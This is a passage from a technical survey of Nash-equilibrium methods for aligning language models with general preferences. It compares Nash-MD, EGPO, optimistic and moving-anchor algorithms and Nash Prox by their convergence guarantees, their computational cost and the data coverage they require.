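A small β has little downside here. A developer who wants an exact equilibrium of some regularised game could release the mixture instead of π_β, but would then have to run two models to generate every response.

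Setting β = 0 already gives the equilibrium for the chosen τ, so the fixed points alone give no reason to prefer a larger β. A larger β may, however, make the path to the equilibrium steadier. In the summarisation experiments of Munos and colleagues, values from 0.125 to 0.375 did better than either extreme. Calandriello and colleagues, however, found no clear difference between IPO-MD and online IPO, which is the β = 0 case.

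Nash-EMA, also from Munos and colleagues, trains the policy against an exponential moving average (EMA) of its own parameters. After each step, the new average is β times the old average plus 1 − β times the current parameters. With β = 0.999, the average mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps. A β of 0 again gives self-play, and a β of 1 gives a fixed opponent, the initial policy. Between these values, the opponent comes from the policy's own recent past instead of a blend with π_ref, although the KL penalty towards π_ref remains. No convergence theorem covers Nash-EMA, because averaging a network's parameters does not average the policies they represent. In the same experiments, it did worse than Nash-MD did with β up to 0.5, and Munos and colleagues suggest that using averaged parameters to approximate an averaged policy may be the reason.

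### Where language models depart from the theory

Normalising the geometric mixture over all complete responses is infeasible, so Nash-MD and IPO-MD mix the two models' log-probabilities one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They normalise the result over the vocabulary, sample a token and repeat. Responses sampled this way follow a different distribution from the geometric mixture over complete responses.

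Suppose both models begin with "yes" or "no" equally often and always follow "no" with the same words. After "yes", one model gives the first of two reasons 90% of the time and the other gives the second reason 90% of the time. With β = 0.5, the exact mixture starts with "yes" only 37.5% of the time, because each response that begins that way is unlikely under one of the models. Token-by-token mixing starts with "yes" 50% of the time, because later disagreement doesn't affect the probability of the first word. Munos and colleagues left the effect of this difference for future work.

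The theory behind Nash-MD assumes that each round finds the exact maximiser of η P(π ≻ m) − KL(π, m). The gradient version takes a single step of the policy-gradient update given earlier for a fixed opponent, but draws the opponent's response from the moving mixture. The part of the KL term meant to keep the new policy near the current one has no effect, because the step starts at the current policy, where that divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Only the learning rate limits how far the policy moves. Munos and colleagues point out that holding the mixture fixed for several gradient steps before updating it would follow the theory more closely. The neural-network version of MTPO also drops this stabilising term. Shani and colleagues argue that the penalty towards π_ref provides enough stability, though they expect the missing term would help.

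In the theorem, the reference policy's weight β is 2/(t + 2), which falls to 0.125 at t = 14 and to about 0.0002 after 10,000 rounds. In the experiments of Munos and colleagues, a constant β of 0.125 performed best, but holding β there changes the fixed point, as the table shows. When training uses τ = 0.008, the mixture is the equilibrium for a larger τ of about 0.0091. Munos and colleagues suggest letting β decay to bring practice closer to the theory.

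INPO avoids these three departures. It trains against a stored copy of π_t for a whole round and never samples from a mixture. But Zhang and colleagues ran only three rounds, and their bound for three rounds is no better than 8/τ². They also trained on the winner and loser of a knockout tournament among eight responses, although the derivation of the loss requires two independent samples.

The theorems for Nash-MD, MTPO and INPO assume that the algorithm can set each response's probability directly. For neural networks, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the last policy converges under self-play with policy gradients, the method equivalent to online IPO, if the penalty is strong enough, meaning τ ≥ G²/m. G limits how quickly the policy's probabilities change with its parameters, and m, which here is a number and not the mixture, measures how steep the training objective is when the policy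 is far from equilibrium. With exact gradients, exploitability in the regularised game then shrinks by a constant factor at each step until it reaches a floor set by the network's limitations. With noisy gradients, the proof also requires batches that grow during training. If τ is below the threshold, the guarantee doesn't apply and training may become unstable.

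## Methods for weak or no regularisation

Anchoring a policy to π_ref makes the last policy converge, but to the equilibrium of the regularised game. In the worked cycle, with π_ref = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the strongest opponent beats that equilibrium 56.4% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 50.4% of the time at τ = 0.01. However, a smaller τ also slows training. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) show in *COMAL* that each step of mirror descent on the regularised game multiplies KL(π*, π) by at most 1 − ητ/2, if η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5). With the largest allowed η, halving the KL divergence takes up to about 70 steps at τ = 0.1 and 6,900 at τ = 0.01.

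As with online IPO, η has to be small compared with τ, or the outward drift of self-play dominates and cycling returns. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same trade-off, in which a stronger penalty speeds up convergence but moves the result further from the original equilibrium.

### Scoring against the next policy

The drift has a precise source. Let m be the geometric mixture from Nash-MD, with weight ητ on π_ref, and suppose an update scores responses against some policy ν:

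π_new(y) ∝ m(y) exp( η P(y ≻ ν) ).

Take logarithms of this update and of the equation for the regularised equilibrium π*, subtract ητ times the second from the first, and compare the averages over ν and π*. The win rates cancel, because P(ν ≻ ν) − P(ν ≻ π*) − P(π* ≻ ν) + P(π* ≻ π*) = 0. What remains is

KL(π*, π_new) = (1 − ητ) [ KL(π*, π) − KL(ν, π) ] − ητ KL(ν, π*) + KL(ν, π_new).

Only the last term can push the policy away from the equilibrium. Plain self-play sets ν = π, so the last term equals the full length of the step. If ν were π_new, the last term would vanish, and each update would multiply the distance by at most 1 − ητ for any step size up to 1/τ. But π_new isn't available until the update is complete, so the methods below use different ways of getting ν close to it.

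### Extragradient: a trial step first

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* takes a trial step and then repeats the step from the same starting point, scoring responses against the trial policy:

ν(y) ∝ m(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π) )

π_new(y) ∝ m(y) exp( η P(y ≻ ν) ).

The two policies differ only because their opponents differ. Hoeffding's lemma and Pinsker's inequality then give KL(ν, π_new) ≤ (η²/4) KL(ν, π). As long as η²/4 ≤ 1 − ητ, the last term in the identity is too small to cancel the progress, and after T steps

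KL(π*, π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π*, π₀).

When τ is small, η can be almost 2, so the number of steps grows as 1/τ instead of 1/τ². With τ = 0.008 and η = 1.9, about 570 exact steps reduce the distance from 62.5, its largest possible starting value, to 0.01. The published Nash-MD bound is still 12.5 after 10,000 steps.

The published EGPO theorem has the same rate but requires η ≤ 1/(τ + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of possible responses. With 1,000 possible responses, the same reduction would take over two million steps, and a language model has far more. The argument above shows that exact updates do not need this restriction.

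Noise is a harder problem. If each estimated win rate has independent noise with variance parameter σ², the theorem's bound grows by 4σ² log(3|Y|)/τ. For a single yes-or-no verdict, σ² can be as high as 1/4. At that value, with three responses and τ = 0.008, the extra term is about 275, which makes the bound useless. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 2,750 verdicts per response at every half-step.

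EGPO can also approximate the original equilibrium. If π_ref is uniform, every policy's KL divergence from it is at most log |Y|, so the regularised equilibrium has an exploitability of at most τ log |Y| in the original game. Setting τ = ε/(4 log |Y|) limits the error from regularisation to half of a target duality gap ε, leaving the other half for incomplete convergence. For a fixed η, EGPO then needs on the order of 1/ε steps, ignoring logarithms. However, a language model's reference policy is far from uniform. If an opponent always gives a response with a reference log-probability of −60, guaranteeing that it wins at most 51% of the time could require a τ of about 0.00017.

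**Avoiding an inner loop.** Methods such as INPO define each new policy as the minimiser of a loss, which a developer can only approximate with a limited number of gradient steps. EGPO instead takes one gradient step on a form of the IPO loss for each half-step. It draws y and y′ uniformly from all possible responses and y″ from the opponent (first π, then ν), and minimises the average of

[ h(y, y′) − ( I(y, y″) − I(y′, y″) ) / τ ]²,

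where h is the log-ratio from IPO and I is 1 if the judge prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Uniform sampling gives every response the same weight in the gradient, so when each response has its own parameter, one gradient step reproduces the exact update.

Uniform sampling from all possible texts would produce gibberish, so in the language-model experiments EGPO samples from the current policy at a temperature of 2, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position. This keeps the text readable, but the equivalence no longer holds exactly.

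*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* applies extragradient updates to the risk-sensitive games described earlier. With noisy updates, the policy settles near the equilibrium, and larger batches bring it closer. Estimating most risk measures from a sample introduces a bias that smaller steps don't remove, so the paper adds a second, faster process to track and correct it.

### Optimistic updates: reusing the last opponent

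Extragradient needs two rounds of sampling and judging for each update. An optimistic method saves one of them by using the previous round's win rates for the trial step. It keeps an auxiliary policy ρ alongside the policy π_t that generates responses:

π_t(y) ∝ ρ_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π_(t−1)) )

ρ_(t+1)(y) ∝ ρ_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ).

Eliminating ρ gives the optimistic Hedge update described earlier. The table shows its effect in the worked cycle, measured as the long-run change in KL(π*, π) per update near the unpenalised equilibrium (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

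| η | Plain self-play | Extragradient | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.2% | −3.1% | −3.3% |
| 5 | +20% | −16% | −28% |
| 10 | +80% | −16% | +193% |

At moderate step sizes, the optimistic update does at least as well as extragradient with half as many preference judgements. At η = 10 the optimistic update diverges, because the previous opponent is a poor estimate of the next one.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who also developed INPO, built optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO) on this update in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. ONPO fits both policies with INPO-style losses on the same batch of comparisons. They bound the average policy's duality gap by 4√D/T with η = 1/2, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one.

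This bound fails for large D. Suppose A always beats B but the starting policy gives A a log-probability of −60, so D = 60. Each round raises A's log-odds by about 0.25. After 100 rounds, the average policy still almost always outputs B, and its duality gap is about 1, which exceeds the stated bound of 0.31. The standard argument for optimistic updates gives a bound of 4D/T instead. This improves on the 1/√T rate of plain self-play and, unlike Ha's more general result, has an explicit constant. However, it guarantees little after three rounds, the number Zhang and colleagues describe as typical in practice.

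Zhang and colleagues also prove that ONPO's last policy approaches the equilibrium exponentially fast if the equilibrium is unique, though they give no explicit rate. The equilibrium is not unique if it uses a response that has an exact duplicate, because any split of their combined probability between the two also gives an equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues drop the uniqueness condition. They analyse the same update under its older name, optimistic multiplicative weights, and assume that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. Let ε be the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the method approaches. Let L be the largest margin between any two responses, and let C measure how strongly win rates react when a policy is away from equilibrium. If ηL is below 1/2, then after a burn-in phase of T₀ steps

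KL(π*, ρ_t) ≤ ε exp( −c (t − T₀) ), with c of order η²ε³C².

During the burn-in, the policy may oscillate or get stuck near an equilibrium among the responses it currently uses, even though a response it rarely gives would beat it. The rare response's probability grows by a roughly constant factor per step, so it takes about log(1/π(y)) / (η × margin) steps to become common. For example, a response with a log-probability of −60 and a margin of 0.1 needs about 600 steps at η = 1.

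The bound on T₀ contains a factor of 1/ε⁶. For ten equally likely responses, this factor is a million, compared with 10⁴⁰ in a 2020 analysis by other researchers. Chen and colleagues don't believe their bound is tight. But they cite a proof that the last policy of this method can converge arbitrarily slowly in some zero-sum games, even with two actions per player, so some dependence on the particular game is unavoidable.

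The full-support assumption is very strong for language models. Every response played with positive probability at an equilibrium ties with the equilibrium policy, so all possible texts, including gibberish, would have to tie with it. A game with a Condorcet winner never meets this condition, although even plain self-play can converge in such a game.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on random games, most of which they built to satisfy the assumption. The games had 10 responses when each response had its own parameter and 100 when a neural network set the probabilities. In the smaller games the method converged exponentially, while regularised methods with τ = 0.001 stalled at a gap that depended on τ. It also did best in the neural games. ONPO did not converge, even though its ideal update is identical to the method's. ONPO approximated each inner minimisation with ten gradient steps,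 whereas Chen and colleagues used EGPO's single-step loss for their method. The failure therefore appears to come from the implementation rather than from optimistic updates themselves. Chen and colleagues did not have the resources to test a language model.

### Moving the anchor

Another approach keeps a strong penalty but changes what it refers to. COMAL, short for convergent meta alignment algorithm, solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. Each round therefore satisfies

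π_(k+1)(y) ∝ π_k(y) exp( P(y ≻ π_(k+1)) / τ ).

This is the ideal update from above with no fixed anchor and η = 1/τ. For any equilibrium π* of the original game, the distance satisfies

KL(π*, π_(k+1)) ≤ KL(π*, π_k) − KL(π_(k+1), π_k),

so it never increases, whatever the value of τ. A heavy penalty makes each regularised game easier to solve but requires more rounds. At τ = 0.1 the worked cycle goes as follows:

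| Round | Policy | KL(π*, π) | Strongest opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) | 0.33 | 60.0% |
| 1 | (0.44, 0.40, 0.16) | 0.19 | 56.4% |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) | 0.10 | 52.0% |
| 3 | (0.57, 0.12, 0.30) | 0.06 | 53.3% |

Near the equilibrium, the policy's distance from it falls by about 44% per round. The strongest opponent's win rate rises in round 3 even though the policy gets closer to the equilibrium, so a temporary rise in exploitability does not prove that a method has failed.

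Liu and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, assuming that some equilibrium uses every response the initial policy can give. For a language model, this raises the same problem as before, because those responses include gibberish. Each round can be solved approximately, as long as it makes enough progress. In a test game with three responses, COMAL's gap fell to around 10⁻¹¹, while mirror descent, iterative DPO and SPPO did not converge and INPO converged to the regularised equilibrium.

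Wang and colleagues independently developed magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) from the same idea. Their inner solver multiplies the distance to each regularised equilibrium by 1/(1 + ητ) at each step, again only if η is small relative to τ. Their theorem about the original game requires the first anchor to give every response nonzero probability, but does not assume a full-support equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence rate for the sequence of anchors.

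MPO's practical version is further from its theory. Wang and colleagues reset the anchor after a fixed number of steps, because it is hard to tell when the policy has reached the regularised equilibrium. In their published objective for language models, the opponent's response is also sampled from the anchor instead of the current policy. Fully solving that objective in each period gives a best response to the anchor. This is plain self-play with η = 1/τ, so the convergence theorem would not apply.

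With a moving anchor, the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not its total distance from the original model, so the policy can drift to responses on which the judge is unreliable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report stable training in their experiments. Moving the anchor makes the most sense for a developer who trusts the judge and wants the penalty only to stabilise training.

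### Adding a second anchor

Nash Prox keeps π_ref and adds a temporary anchor at the previous policy. Tiapkin and colleagues developed it after analysing online IPO for neural networks and finding that a small τ causes problems even without an inner loop.

**Why online IPO needs a minimum penalty.** The convergence proof for online IPO requires a penalty τ ≥ G²/m, where G and m describe the network. This minimum is needed because exploitability compares a policy with its best response, which changes whenever the policy does.

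In the regularised game, the KL divergence of a policy from its best response equals its exploitability divided by τ. An exploitability of 0.01 therefore gives a divergence of 0.1 at τ = 0.1 and 1.25 at τ = 0.008. The larger the divergence, the more a training step can shift the comparison, until the shift outweighs the step's progress. Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the condition is necessary or only an artefact of the proof. A similar algorithm does not need the condition when probabilities can be set directly.

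The moving best response is also why batches have to grow. When the objective is fixed, the error caused by a noisy gradient is proportional to the square of the step size, so shrinking the steps is enough. When the best response moves, part of the error is proportional to the step size itself, and only less noisy gradients, which require larger batches, can remove it. The proof uses batches that grow in proportion to the number of steps taken, so T steps need on the order of T² comparisons.

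| Setting | Updates for exploitability ε | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, a separate parameter for each response | about 1/ε | about 1/ε² |
| Many prompts, a sufficiently regular parameterised policy | about 1/ε² | about 1/ε⁴ |

These rates omit constants and logarithmic factors. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by roughly 100 with one prompt and 10,000 with many. The difference arises because gradients can be very large on prompts where π_ref makes some responses extremely unlikely. The faster rate also holds with many prompts if the inverse of the smallest reference probability has a finite average over prompts, although the constants would still be enormous for language models.

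**The proximal-point method.** To avoid the minimum penalty, Tiapkin and colleagues solve a sequence of games with a second KL penalty. In round k each player pays

τ KL(π, π_ref) + λ KL(π, π_k),

where π_k is the previous round's solution. This is the same as a game with one penalty of weight τ + λ towards a geometric mixture of π_ref and π_k. A large λ makes each game stable enough for self-play, even when τ is small. Once π_k reaches the regularised equilibrium, the second penalty no longer pulls the policy anywhere else, so the method keeps its original target.

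By the identity above, KL(π*, π_k) shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + τ/λ per round if every round solves its game exactly. The published theorem gives a factor of 1 + τ/(2λ) and allows approximate solutions, which add an error proportional to 1/τ². With λ = 10τ, halving the KL divergence takes at most 8 exact rounds, or at most 15 at the published rate. Including the work inside each round, the total numbers of updates and comparisons are of the same order as in the table above, but there is no minimum τ.

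**Nash Prox in practice.** The practical version replaces π_k with a target model whose parameters are an exponential moving average of those of the current model:

new target = (1 − κ) × old target + κ × current parameters.

A constant κ corresponds to about 1/κ gradient steps per round. Tiapkin and colleagues found that decreasing κ during training, so that the target moves more and more slowly, worked better. Nash-EMA and Nash Prox both average parameters, but Nash-EMA uses the averaged model as the opponent, while Nash Prox uses it as an anchor and plays against the current policy.

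Nash Prox's training loss has the same form as INPO's, with the target policy in place of INPO's stored policy and η = 1/(τ + λ). The important difference is that Nash Prox compares responses from the policy in training, while INPO compares responses from the stored policy. The opponent in Nash Prox therefore changes as the policy learns, and each round is meant to find an equilibrium rather than take a single mirror-descent step. The convergence theorem does not cover the moving average.

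Tiapkin and colleagues compared methods on a synthetic game in which each prompt is a random matrix that determines preferences among a fixed set of responses. The Bradley–Terry model does not fit these preferences, and a neural network has to generalise across prompts. Over 25 random seeds, Nash Prox with λ = 10τ reached lower exploitability than online IPO, online DPO, Nash-MD and EGPO. Online DPO diverged, and EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilise training.

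Exploitability did not fall steadily for any of the baselines. Tiapkin and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the stability condition is necessary. It shows that steady improvement can fail in practice, but exploitability can rise even while a policy is converging, as in the worked example of a moving anchor. The synthetic game is stronger evidence that a method can have excellent guarantees for exact updates and still train poorly with a network.

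### What each method guarantees

In the table, "exact updates" means that the algorithm sets every response's probability directly, using exact win rates. Convergence rates omit logarithmic factors, T is the number of updates, and ε is the target exploitability or duality gap.

| Method | Target game | Policy covered | Rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | original | average | 1/√T | exact updates |
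| Nash-MD, INPO | regularised | last | 1/T | exact updates; for INPO, bounded log-ratios to π_ref |
| EGPO | regularised | last | (1 − ητ)^T | exact updates; noise adds a floor |
| EGPO with τ proportional to ε | original | last | 1/ε updates | exact updates, uniform π_ref |
| ONPO | original | average | 1/T | exact updates |
| ONPO | original | last | exponential, rate not explicit | exact updates, unique equilibrium |
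| Optimistic multiplicative weights | original | last | exponential after a burn-in | exact updates, full-support equilibrium |
| COMAL | original | last | none for the sequence of anchors | full-support equilibrium, regularised games solved well enough |
| MPO | original | last | none for the sequence of anchors | first anchor gives every response some probability |
| Online IPO | regularised | last | 1/ε updates for one prompt, 1/ε² for many | τ ≥ G²/m, growing batches, a sufficiently regular network |
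| Proximal point with self-play | regularised | last | same as online IPO | as for online IPO, but no minimum τ |
| Nash Prox with a moving average | regularised | none | none | no theorem |

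## What each method costs in computation and data

The convergence rates above are measured in updates, but some updates take far more computation than others. Offline IPO generates no responses during training, while each EGPO update generates six per prompt. Learning an equilibrium adds little computation to online training. It increases the data requirement more, because the comparisons have to cover opponents that are not yet known.

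### Counting one update

The table shows what one update requires per prompt. A judge call is one comparison in one order, so averaging both orders doubles the number of judge calls.

| Method | Models held besides the judge | Responses generated | Judge calls | Gradient passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO | policy, reference | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy gradient against a fixed μ | policy, reference | 1, plus 1 stored | 1 | 1 |
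| Online IPO | policy, reference | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SPO, SPPO | policy; for SPPO also the round's starting policy | K | K(K − 1)/2 | 1 |
| Nash-MD | policy, reference | 2, one of them using both models | 1 | 1 |
| EGPO | policy, reference, trial policy | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Moving anchor (COMAL, MPO) | policy, anchor, any copy the inner solver keeps | at least 2 | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| Nash Prox | policy, reference, target | 2 | 1 | 1 |

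Methods that work in rounds, such as SPPO, can take several gradient passes over the same responses. In offline IPO, the reference model's log-probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once and then unload the reference.

Each of EGPO's two half-steps uses three responses and two comparisons. The program must also store the original parameters for the second half-step while it samples from the trial policy.

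A frozen model takes much less memory than the one being trained. Training a 7-billion-parameter policy with the Adam optimiser in mixed precision takes about 112 gigabytes for weights, gradients and optimiser state (16 bytes per parameter), while a frozen copy takes 14. Excluding activations, online IPO with a 2-billion-parameter judge takes 130 gigabytes in total, and adding Nash Prox's target model raises this to 144. Tiapkin and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. With these adapters, the target model added negligible memory, because the policy, target and reference can share the same frozen weights.

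### Paying for comparisons

SPO and SPPO compare every pair of responses in a group. With K = 8 responses per prompt, that takes 28 comparisons, whereas a reward model needs 8 calls. Over 20,000 prompts, SPO and SPPO need 560,000 comparisons, or 1.12 million if each pair is compared in both orders, while a reward model needs 160,000 calls.

The difference in the number of tokens the judge processes is even larger, because each comparison contains two responses. If the prompt and every response are 500 tokens long, 28 comparisons take 42,000 tokens and 8 scores take 8,000. The judge may still not be the bottleneck, because it can process a whole text in parallel, while the policy has to generate each response one token at a time, for a total of 4,000 tokens.

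Neither target requires a full tournament. Online IPO could split eight responses into four pairs and make four calls. INPO's knockout tournament takes ten calls, seven to find the winner and three to find the loser among the four first-round losers.

### Why Nash-MD needs two models at every token

Nash-MD's opponent mixes the policy and the reference one token at a time. For example, if only two tokens are possible, and the policy gives the first a probability of 80% while the reference gives it 20%, the mixture gives it 74% at β = 0.125. Both models' probabilities depend on every token already sampled, so both models have to process each token before the program can sample the next one.

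Online IPO runs one model twice per prompt. If the policy and the reference are the same size, Nash-MD does the equivalent of three such runs, and IPO-MD does four because both of its responses come from the mixture. Generation therefore takes 1.5 times as much computation with Nash-MD as with Online IPO, and twice as much with IPO-MD. The software can make the difference much larger, since fast generation engines normally sample from one model at a time.

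### Measured costs

Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of their language-model experiments because they estimated that each would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration with current implementations. They attributed this to mixture sampling in Nash-MD and to the repeated unloading and reloading of the optimiser in EGPO's reference code. Nash Prox and the baselines they did run took about 33 GPU-hours each, or about 11 hours on two A100 GPUs and a third GPU for the judge.

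That is a ratio of about 30. Nash-MD's additional generation accounts for a factor of 1.5 at most, and EGPO is at most four times online IPO in every column of the table, so most of the gap must come from the implementations. The gap still matters to anyone who has to use them. Tiapkin and colleagues searched over 27 settings for Nash Prox at 33 GPU-hours each. The total, about 890 GPU-hours, is less than their estimate for one run of Nash-MD.

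Other evidence also suggests that these methods can run at reasonable speed. Calandriello and colleagues trained Nash-MD and IPO-MD alongside online IPO, using 16 of Google's TPU v5e chips for online training, and reported that 20,000 steps typically took 24 hours. They didn't break the speed down by method, and their policy had only 770 million parameters. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* reports running both EGPO and Nash-MD for ten epochs on a 2-billion-parameter model, with responses capped at 64 tokens, compared with 256 in Tiapkin and colleagues' work.

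More recent measurements come from *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, which compares INPO with two methods that explore deliberately, XPO and DENPO. XPO adds an exploration term to online DPO, and DENPO trains a second policy to choose some of the responses. Dividing each paper's total by the number of prompts processed gives a rough common scale:

| Method | Policy size | Hardware | Device-hours per 1,000 prompts |
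|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, online IPO, Nash Prox | 4 billion | 2 A100s and a judge GPU | 0.41 |
| Nash-MD, EGPO (estimate) | 4 billion | not run | about 12 |
| Online methods of Calandriello and colleagues | 770 million | 16 TPU v5e chips | 0.60 |
| INPO | 8 billion | 8 H100s | 0.36 |
| XPO | 8 billion | 8 H100s | 0.63 |
| DENPO | 8 billion | 8 H100s | 0.80 |

Hardware, response lengths and the number of responses per prompt differ, so only the last three rows are directly comparable. XPO generates 16 responses per prompt and INPO generates eight, which helps explain why XPO uses more computation. DENPO also generates eight but trains two policies in each round, and takes 2.2 times as many GPU-hours as INPO.

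The judge was a reward model, and the program scored both responses again for each comparison, so INPO's ten comparisons took 20 scores. Storing the scores would have reduced that to eight, one for each response.

Open-source code for these methods varies in quality. TRL, a widely used library for training language models on preferences, includes a Nash-MD trainer, but in version 0.13.0 it sampled from the wrong policy when the model used adapters. The EGPO team found the error, corrected it in their own copy and released their code. For MPO, they used an unpublished codebase from MPO's developers. With an older Nash-MD trainer, it is worth checking which model generates the opponent's responses.

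### The part of the bill that belongs to the equilibrium

A developer training online against a fixed μ generates one new response per prompt, because they can reuse stored responses from μ. In self-play the opponent keeps changing, so its response has to be new as well. Online IPO learns from both responses.

Learning an equilibrium adds about one generation per prompt to online training. Only some algorithms also use tournaments, mixture sampling, half-steps or target models. Switching from offline to online training adds much more computation, but a developer may do that anyway to get good results against a fixed opponent.

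A changing opponent also produces unforeseen pairs of responses that need to be judged. A fixed set of human judgements is enough only if it already contains the relevant comparisons.

### What a fixed dataset has to contain

With μ fixed, finding the best response is an ordinary single-agent problem. The usual measure of how well the data covers a target policy is C, the largest ratio of how often the policy gives a response to how often that response appears in the data. If the best response always gives A and A makes up 5% of the data, C is 20. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof that a finite C is necessary and sufficient. For single-step problems, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as C/ε². If C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data.

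Data that covers the target policy can be enough to find the best response to a fixed policy μ, but it is not enough to find an equilibrium. Suppose a dataset compares A with B and C with B, but never A with C. A beats B 95% of the time, and C beats B 90% of the time. If μ always gives B, the best response is A. But the data is consistent with both a world in which A always beats C and one in which C always beats A. Any policy a developer computes from the data has an exploitability of at least 0.25 in one of these worlds.

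Without a direct comparison of A and C, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that A beats C 68% of the time. RLHF needs less data partly because it assumes the results of comparisons nobody made.

The missing comparisons can be rare even when the dataset is large. If μ generates A and C 1% of the time each, about 200 of 10,000 independently drawn pairs include A, which is enough to estimate P(A ≻ μ) with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Only about two pairs compare A with C.

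The condition for equilibria is called unilateral coverage, and *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) gives a formal definition. For the preference game, let d(y, y′) be the share of the data that compares y with y′. There must be a constant C such that, for every opponent π′ and every pair of responses,

π*(y) π′(y′) ≤ C d(y, y′).

The data must therefore include comparisons between the equilibrium's responses and every response an opponent might play. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for meaningful guarantees in zero-sum games, and says that data covering only the equilibrium policy is not enough for any such guarantee.

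Not every pair needs to be compared, however. If A is a Condorcet winner, comparing A with each alternative is enough. Similarly, *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves that in games with a KL penalty, the learned equilibrium is close to the true one as long as the estimates are accurate for comparisons involving the true equilibrium's responses. This is because errors in the preference matrix enter the stability formula given earlier only through comparisons with one of the two equilibria. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) credits Qiwen Cui and Simon Du with showing in 2022 that the data requirement can then grow with the sum of the players' numbers of options instead of their product.

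A developer can't check the condition before training because the equilibrium isn't yet known. A KL penalty partly solves this problem. In the regularised game, a best-response policy gives any response at most e^(1/τ) times as often as π_ref does, so data sampled from π_ref always covers the game in principle. But this factor is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and has 55 digits at τ = 0.008.

A learned preference model makes missing comparisons harder to notice but doesn't replace them. It returns a probability for any pair of responses, even pairs unlike those in its training data, and the policy then trains on that estimate, however unreliable. The remedy is to collect new comparisons between the current policy's responses and those of the strongest competing policies.

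### The cost of finding rare responses

Collecting data online helps only if the samples include the responses that matter. For example, a response might beat all others every time but have probability e^(−25) under the starting model. With τ = 0.01, the policy at the regularised equilibrium gives this response almost always, but someone sampling from the starting model would need about 72 billion samples on average to see it once.

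*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* turns this difficulty into a lower bound for INPO. In one constructed game with n samples per round, if

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4τ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every policy up to round T has a duality gap above some constant. At τ = 0.008, this means that INPO fails at least half the time with fewer than about 4.7 trillion samples. At τ = 0.1 the bound says almost nothing. It is a worst case, so it doesn't predict how INPO behaves on a typical task.

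Optimising against a fixed policy has the same problem, because the rare response in the example is also the best response to the starting model. Ordinary online DPO can take just as long to find such responses. Learning the equilibrium requires a second search, for responses that would beat the current policy.

Theory had already suggested that general preferences are harder to learn from. In 2023 Yuanhao Wang, Qinghua Liu and Chi Jin showed that learning from reward-based preferences reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with little extra computation or data, while learning from general preferences leads to finding an equilibrium in a multi-agent problem. In 2024 Chenlu Ye and colleagues gave an online method whose regret, the total shortfall over all rounds, grows as √T without the exponential factor. But the method has to fit an explicit preference model and call a solver for the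 whole game.

Exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), the main theoretical method in *Efficient Exploration*, removes both requirements. It trains a separate explorer policy to write responses about which the current policy is most uncertain, given the existing data. Each round compares the current policy's responses with the explorer's and with those from earlier policies. The update resembles INPO's, but adds a term that keeps the policy close to its own recent samples. Regret again grows as √T, with no exponential dependence on 1/τ.

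This improves how the required computation and data scale, but the amounts are still impractical. Round t requires about t³ preference queries, so the first 100 rounds require about 26 million in total. With the published constants and τ = 0.008, the bound on average regret per round falls below 1 only after more than 10¹⁵ rounds. A variant called BENPO reduces the growth of regret to log T, but it needs a game solver again.

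DENPO is the version that needs little enough computation to use with language models. After two rounds and 31 GPU-hours, it scored higher on four chat benchmarks than XPO did after three rounds and 38 GPU-hours. Six rounds of INPO took 46 GPU-hours, close to the 48 for three rounds of DENPO, but INPO's final scores were lower than DENPO's and lower than those of its own best earlier checkpoint. These comparisons use one training run per method.

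It is doubtful that exploration explains the result. DENPO replaces the search for uncertain responses with an explorer that favours whatever the latest update made more likely. The exact solution of its objective is

explorer(y) ∝ π_(t−1)(y) × ( π_t(y) / π_(t−1)(y) )^(1/b),

where b is the weight of a KL penalty. For b below 1 this continues the last update further in the same direction. A response that both policies almost never write can stay just as rare under the explorer, and that is the case behind the lower bound.

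## Judging a trained policy and reading the published comparisons

A falling training loss doesn't show whether a policy has reached either target, or which one. The loss can fall while the win rate also falls, and in online training the data used to compute the loss keeps changing. Developers have to measure the policy's win rate against other policies, and their choice of opponents determines which target they are testing for.

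### Checking the equations on samples

A developer can turn the earlier equations for the two penalised targets into a test. If π is the best response to μ, then

P(y ≻ μ) − τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

has the same value for every response y. If π is the regularised equilibrium, the same holds with π in place of μ. The test is to sample several responses per prompt from π, estimate each one's win rate against μ and against π, subtract the log-ratio term, and see which version varies less between responses.

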